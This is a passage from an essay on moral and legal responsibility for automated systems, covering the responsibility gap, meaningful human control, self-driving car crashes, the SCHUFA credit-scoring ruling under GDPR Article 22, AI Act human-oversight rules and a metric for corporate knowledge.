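Elish worries that the wrong person gets the blame, or too much of it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried instead that with some machines nobody can fairly be blamed. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual principle that people are responsible only for what they understand and can control. This works well for ordinary machines. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

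Machines that learn after they leave the factory fit neither description. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The owner didn't tell the lift to do this. The manufacturer built it correctly but could not have predicted how it would behave after changing its own settings. Learning by trial and error also makes some errors unavoidable, so the mistake doesn't mean the lift was badly designed. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that the traditional idea of responsibility cannot close.

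The usual reply is that ordinary law closes most of the gap. Negligence law requires that a careful person would have foreseen this kind of harm, but not the particular accident. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is responsible for the bite. Product liability can go further and make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the danger. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a later book chapter, also argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

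The reply applies well to the Tempe crash. It was easy to predict that test software would sometimes misidentify people, which is why Uber employed safety drivers, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. People chose to make the software discard past positions, wait a second before braking and ignore the possibility of jaywalking, and none of those choices depended on the software having learned something unexpected.

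Some of the gap remains, because compensation is not the same as blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the reply look more complete than it is. Uber's settlement compensated Herzberg's family but did not establish who had acted wrongly. To charge an individual at Uber, a prosecutor would have had to find one whose conduct was bad enough to be a crime. The engineer who designed the one-second delay could point to the safety driver, and the manager who removed the second driver could say that the tablet had made the job easier. Their decisions were much more dangerous together than separately, but this is a familiar difficulty with large organisations and would arise even if the software never learned anything.

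### Whose reasons did the car respond to?

It would be better to keep such gaps from opening. *Meaningful human control* was first a demand in debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep it but had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supply one. They adapt a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions for a system that may include people as well as machines:

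- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

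A system can behave well for a long time without meeting the first condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves had been photographed in it. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Uber's software similarly relied on crosswalks as a sign that someone meant to cross the road. This works in most places where people cross, but the morally important fact is that a person is about to walk in front of the car, whether or not she is at a crosswalk.

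The car failed the tracking condition because everyone at Uber presumably wanted it to stop for a person in the road, and it did not. The one-second delay shows that it did respond to another of Uber's reasons, the wish to avoid sudden and unnecessary stops. The delay would have mattered less if Vasquez, who was also part of the system, had been watching. But a design that depends on her attention has to respond to the fact that people lose concentration, and Uber had no working method of detecting when she did.

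Designers can also improve tracking by simplifying the surroundings, for instance with separate lanes that keep automated cars away from pedestrians. Uber took a similar approach when it resumed testing in December 2018, restricting its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph.

It is less clear whether Uber met the tracing condition. Vasquez had trained for at least three weeks and knew that the software had limits and that she was supposed to step in. The engineers knew how the software handled emergencies. If the condition requires only that someone be in a position to understand the system and their own responsibility for it, Uber may well have met the condition.

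Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that people must be able and motivated in practice to do what the system requires of them, and that designers may need psychological evidence to find out whether they are. By that standard Uber failed, because decades of research had found that people are bad at the job it gave Vasquez. They also describe a military case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave its use to commanders who overestimate it. Similarly, Uber's engineers relied on the driver to handle what the software could not, while the driver behaved as if the software could handle everything.

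The stricter reading is more useful, since almost any company can name somebody who was in a position to understand. It also helps establish when responsibility began. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Vasquez looked up too late to help Herzberg, but her responsibility dates from when she began watching her phone, and Uber's from the previous autumn, when it removed the second person from the car.

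### A jury divides the fault

The owner of a partly automated car can be in much the same position as Vasquez, but without the training or pay. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to such cars, including Teslas with the driver-assistance system Autopilot. Elish notes that Tesla advertised Autopilot's independence while the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted in 2015 that drivers could not yet "abdicate responsibility".

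In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of a road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and her family, who then sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault, especially because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

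On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, although the jury found the driver twice as responsible. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to take its case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

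In both crashes, a driver was distracted by a phone while software was steering, but a jury ordered Tesla to pay heavy damages, while Uber never faced a trial. Much of the difference comes from the kind of case. A civil jury in Florida can assign each party a percentage of the fault, and needs only to find that the party was more likely than not at fault. A criminal court has to decide whether one defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, so it couldn't assign Uber a share of the blame in Vasquez's case. If Herzberg's family had not settled, a civil jury might have divided the fault for her death similarly.

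The percentages are rough judgments, and another jury could easily have put McGee's share at 60% instead of 67%. But by dividing responsibility, the jury rejected both the idea that a driver who ignores the road relieves the manufacturer of all responsibility and the idea that a badly designed system excuses the driver. In Tempe, the driver was an employee whom Uber had trained, scheduled and filmed, so there is a good argument that Uber's share should be larger than Tesla's.

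### The strike on a school in Minab

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with an attack on a military target. If children are there, the system must make the officer who relies on it aware of them, and the attack must change accordingly. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the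 time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If the intelligence was out of date, the attack failed the tracking condition, whether the intelligence came from people or software, because it would have looked the same with or without children in the building. Amodei's point about the final decision doesn't settle whether anyone had meaningful control. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working at once, but an officer who approves a target still needs enough time and information to reject it. An officer who had neither could become a moral crumple zone, while one who ignored a clear warning would deserve much of the blame. The NTSB could tell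 these possibilities apart in Tempe because it had the car's data and a recording of the driver's eyes. The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by 26 November 2026, so outsiders can't yet say who knew what when the strike went ahead.

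## Credit scores and the law on automated decisions

A bank employee who rejects a loan application because of a low credit score is in a similar position to an officer who approves a target, though much less is at stake. Her name is on the decision, but a computer may have determined it before she opened the file. European law gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a decision about them, so a bank and the agency that scores its customers each have a reason to say that the other decided.

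### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics, assumes that the person will behave as the group has, and sends the resulting probability to banks and other customers. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which facts it had used or how much each counted, saying that this was a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions.

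OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA. OQ then went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

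Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. A company can automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the result. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

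At first sight, OQ had none of these rights against either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, but it was the lender that had refused her a loan, and a lender can keep its refusals from counting as "solely" automated by having an employee approve each one.

### When a score is a decision

The CJEU held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

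The Court also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because it would not have made the decision. The lender might have to explain it but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank, and its staff approve 20 of them. If the bank replaced the staff with a rule that refused everyone with a low score, 980 people would get the same answer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the staff contribute little, because staff who read every file carefully and never looked at the score might have refused the same 980 people. To find out whether a bank draws strongly on a score, a court needs to know how the staff reached their decisions as well as how often those decisions matched the score.

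Under the ruling, producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision, even when a person at the bank signs off on the outcome. The lawyer Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that credit agencies, not just lenders, must now comply with Article 22. The Court could look at the score's effect on the applicant, so it did not need to decide whether the score was part of the bank's thinking or only influenced it.

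By this reasoning, whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on what its customers do with the score. The same score could be a decision when a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only information when a landlord meets the applicant and asks about her job. SCHUFA responded to the judgment by saying that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. That may well be true, but customers who want to keep using the scores have a reason to say so.

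Under the judgment, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applied, but none fits it easily. OQ had wanted a contract with the lender, not with SCHUFA, and people seldom give a credit agency their explicit consent. German law's rules on credit scores cover how a business may use a score, not how an agency may produce one. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether those rules were enough, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

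### A right to an explanation

SCHUFA's argument about trade secrets came up again in a later case. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually used on her data.

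Handing over a formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that an agency might explain how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. For instance, it could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two years instead of six months. If an agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it has to show that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

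This helps applicants find mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. It is less useful for finding out whether the whole system is unfair, because each applicant learns only about her own case.

### How courts test human review

The EU's data protection authorities have long said in their guidance that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

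A court of appeal in Amsterdam applied a similar test in April 2023, months before the SCHUFA judgment. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court regarded this review as little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that the reviewers were qualified to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers.

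Austria's highest administrative court applied the SCHUFA ruling two weeks later. The country's employment service had developed software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and the estimates would help determine how much support they got. A lower court had approved the software because human advisers made the final decision. The higher court overturned that judgment and sent the case back because the lower court had not examined how much the estimates would influence the advisers.

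The rate at which reviewers overrule software is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. Poland once used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. If the software was wrong about 5% of people, the clerks missed at least four out of five errors, but if it was wrong about only 0.5%, they might have caught them all. A low rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is good evidence about the reviewers only if someone has independently checked a sample of the cases.

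### Plans to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The current text begins with a person's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, while the new text would set out when companies may make them. It would also let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. A lender could then argue that it needed to automate its refusals even if its staff could have assessed the applications. A score could still count as a decision, as in the SCHUFA case, but the exception would be easier to use.

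The EU's data protection bodies objected in February 2026, and want the law to keep the ban in principle that the Court had found in Article 22, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. An early draft by the Council, which represents the member states, left out the Commission's change, as the digital rights group EDRi reported with approval in *The Digital Omnibus*. In June, a joint draft from two Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

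The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can start only when Parliament has a position too, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Article 22 applies as it stands until the two sides agree.

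Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but changed its version with a 2025 act. Companies may now generally make fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Under the act, a decision is fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts will also have to decide how much human review is enough to count as meaningful.

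### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 22 mainly concerns decisions that no person really made. The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, assumes that a person will be supervising the system and regulates what that person must be able to do. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for assessing people's creditworthiness, though not for detecting financial fraud. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

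- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires whoever uses the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

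Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but the trial of doctors trained in AI literacy suggests that knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. A provider could satisfy much of the list with a good manual, an on-screen warning and an override button, even if overseers rarely pressed the button when they should. However, Article 14 calls for effective oversight, and a strict regulator could read that as requiring providers to test how many errors overseers catch.

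These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but a part of the Digital Omnibus that has been in force since July postponed them (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that includes credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Until December 2027, someone like OQ has to rely mostly on the GDPR.

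### Can a human reviewer make things worse?

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 may do more harm than good. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies from around the world that require human oversight of government algorithms. His first objection is that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to follow bad advice from software, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

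He also argues that the policies legitimise systems that governments ought not to use. For example, a credit system might often misjudge people who have recently moved to the country. A regulator might forbid a bank to use it alone but allow it if an employee reviews every refusal. If the employee gets 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each, and she can't see why the system gave someone a low score. Her reviews barely help the applicants, but they are the reason the regulator allowed the system. If the refusals cause a scandal, the bank can also blame her for not catching them, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

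Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. He calls this institutional oversight because it no longer relies on individual employees to make a bad system acceptable.

The employee in this example arguably fails because the bank has given her an impossible job. Reviewers can do well if they have time, information and authority. The best evidence for this comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although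 nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own opinion.

The hotline staff did not catch every error, and one office can't show that reviewers elsewhere would do as well. But the study refutes the idea that people always go along with software. It is also consistent with Green's proposal, since Allegheny County could have offered this kind of evidence in support of its system. Most existing laws assume that reviewers can catch errors, while Green would make the agency show this before it uses the software.

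I think Green is right about this, at least for credit. A bank could give its employee half an hour for each refusal, but 240 refusals would take 15 people a full day, and the bank probably bought the scores to avoid that expense. It could limit her to borderline cases, which would save money but miss an applicant whose score was badly wrong. Even with enough time and authority, she would lack information if the agency kept its method secret. The explanation that the Court of Justice said in 2025 applicants are entitled to would help her too, if she received it before she signed.

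### What does a company know?

A bank might use a scoring system for years without any employee realising that it treats one group of applicants unfairly. A company's liability often depends on what it knew, which courts traditionally determine by looking at what its people knew. Some courts consider only the senior managers who direct the company, while others combine what different employees knew. Neither approach deals well with a fact that software could find in the company's files in minutes but that nobody has looked for.

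Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure a company's knowledge by what its people and systems together can find out. The idea comes from the extended mind thesis, which Perrier applies to companies and their databases. Each method a company has for establishing a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − e) ÷ (1 + t ÷ T)

Here e is the chance that the method gives a wrong answer, t is how long it takes, and T is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score for the fact is the score of its best method. The company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which could vary between legal standards. Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a simulation.

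Suppose the fact is that the bank refuses recent immigrants far more often than other people with the same income and debts. With a reference time of ten hours, three methods would score as follows.

| Method | Time | Chance of error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees read the files | 90 hours | 2% | 0.10 |
| A reliable AI system searches them | 1 hour | 10% | 0.82 |
| An unreliable AI system searches them | 1 hour | 30% | 0.64 |

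A bank that could only read the files by hand would fall far below the threshold. If it bought the reliable AI system, it would pass, even though the files had not changed. The unreliable system is just as fast but would leave the bank below the threshold.

Passing the threshold does not by itself mean that the bank actually knew. Perrier matches the scores to categories that the law already has:

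- *Actual knowledge*, if the company ran a fast and reliable search and got the answer.
- *Constructive knowledge*, if it could have run one but didn't, so that the law treats it as if it had known.
- *Wilful blindness*, if it suspected the truth and deliberately avoided a quick search that would have confirmed it.
- *Recklessness*, if it relied on a system despite evidence that the system was unreliable.

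In one of Perrier's examples, an analyst in a drug trial notices signs of a serious side effect. A simple test would confirm it, but her manager fears for the drug's approval and tells her to stick to the agreed plan. If the drug later harmed patients, the company could not defend itself by saying that nobody knew. Courts can already reach that result, but the proposal would change the evidence, because a judge could use company records to find out how long the test would have taken and how often it was wrong. A bank with the reliable AI system would likewise find it hard to plead ignorance just because no employee had asked the right question.

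The metric makes such disputes look more exact than they are, because someone has to choose the reference time. With a reference time of one hour instead of ten, the reliable AI system would score only 0.45, and the bank would not count as knowing. With 1,000 hours, even reading the files by hand would score 0.90. Perrier's simulation has the same problem. It compares two imaginary companies that search 62 documents for the answers to four questions. The company with the old keyword search fails two of them because it misses documents that use euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing. It answers the other two correctly in about six seconds, but its scores of 0.63 and 0.62 are below the threshold, though few judges would accept that a company doesn't know something it can look up that quickly.

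Rupert's objection about directory assistance applies here too. A large company with a good search system could reach the threshold for millions of facts that nobody has any reason to look up. Perrier limits the problem by counting only legally relevant facts and by requiring that a company actually searched before it is treated as having actual knowledge. For constructive knowledge, a court would still have to decide whether a reasonable company would have thought to search, which can't be determined from the score.

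The metric might also give companies a reason to test their software too little. To be cautious, Perrier uses the highest error rate that is statistically plausible given how much the company has tested the system. Suppose the bank tests its AI search on 20 cases and finds one error. The measured rate is 5%, but with so few cases the highest plausible rate is about 32%, and the score is 0.61. If it tests 200 cases and finds ten errors, the measured rate is still 5%, but the highest plausible rate falls to about 14% and the score rises to 0.78. Under the metric, the bank has gone from not knowing to knowing just by testing its software properly. Perrier responds that using an untested system for important decisions may itself be reckless. Courts would have to enforce that rule strictly, because otherwise a company could limit what it was deemed to know by testing as little as possible.
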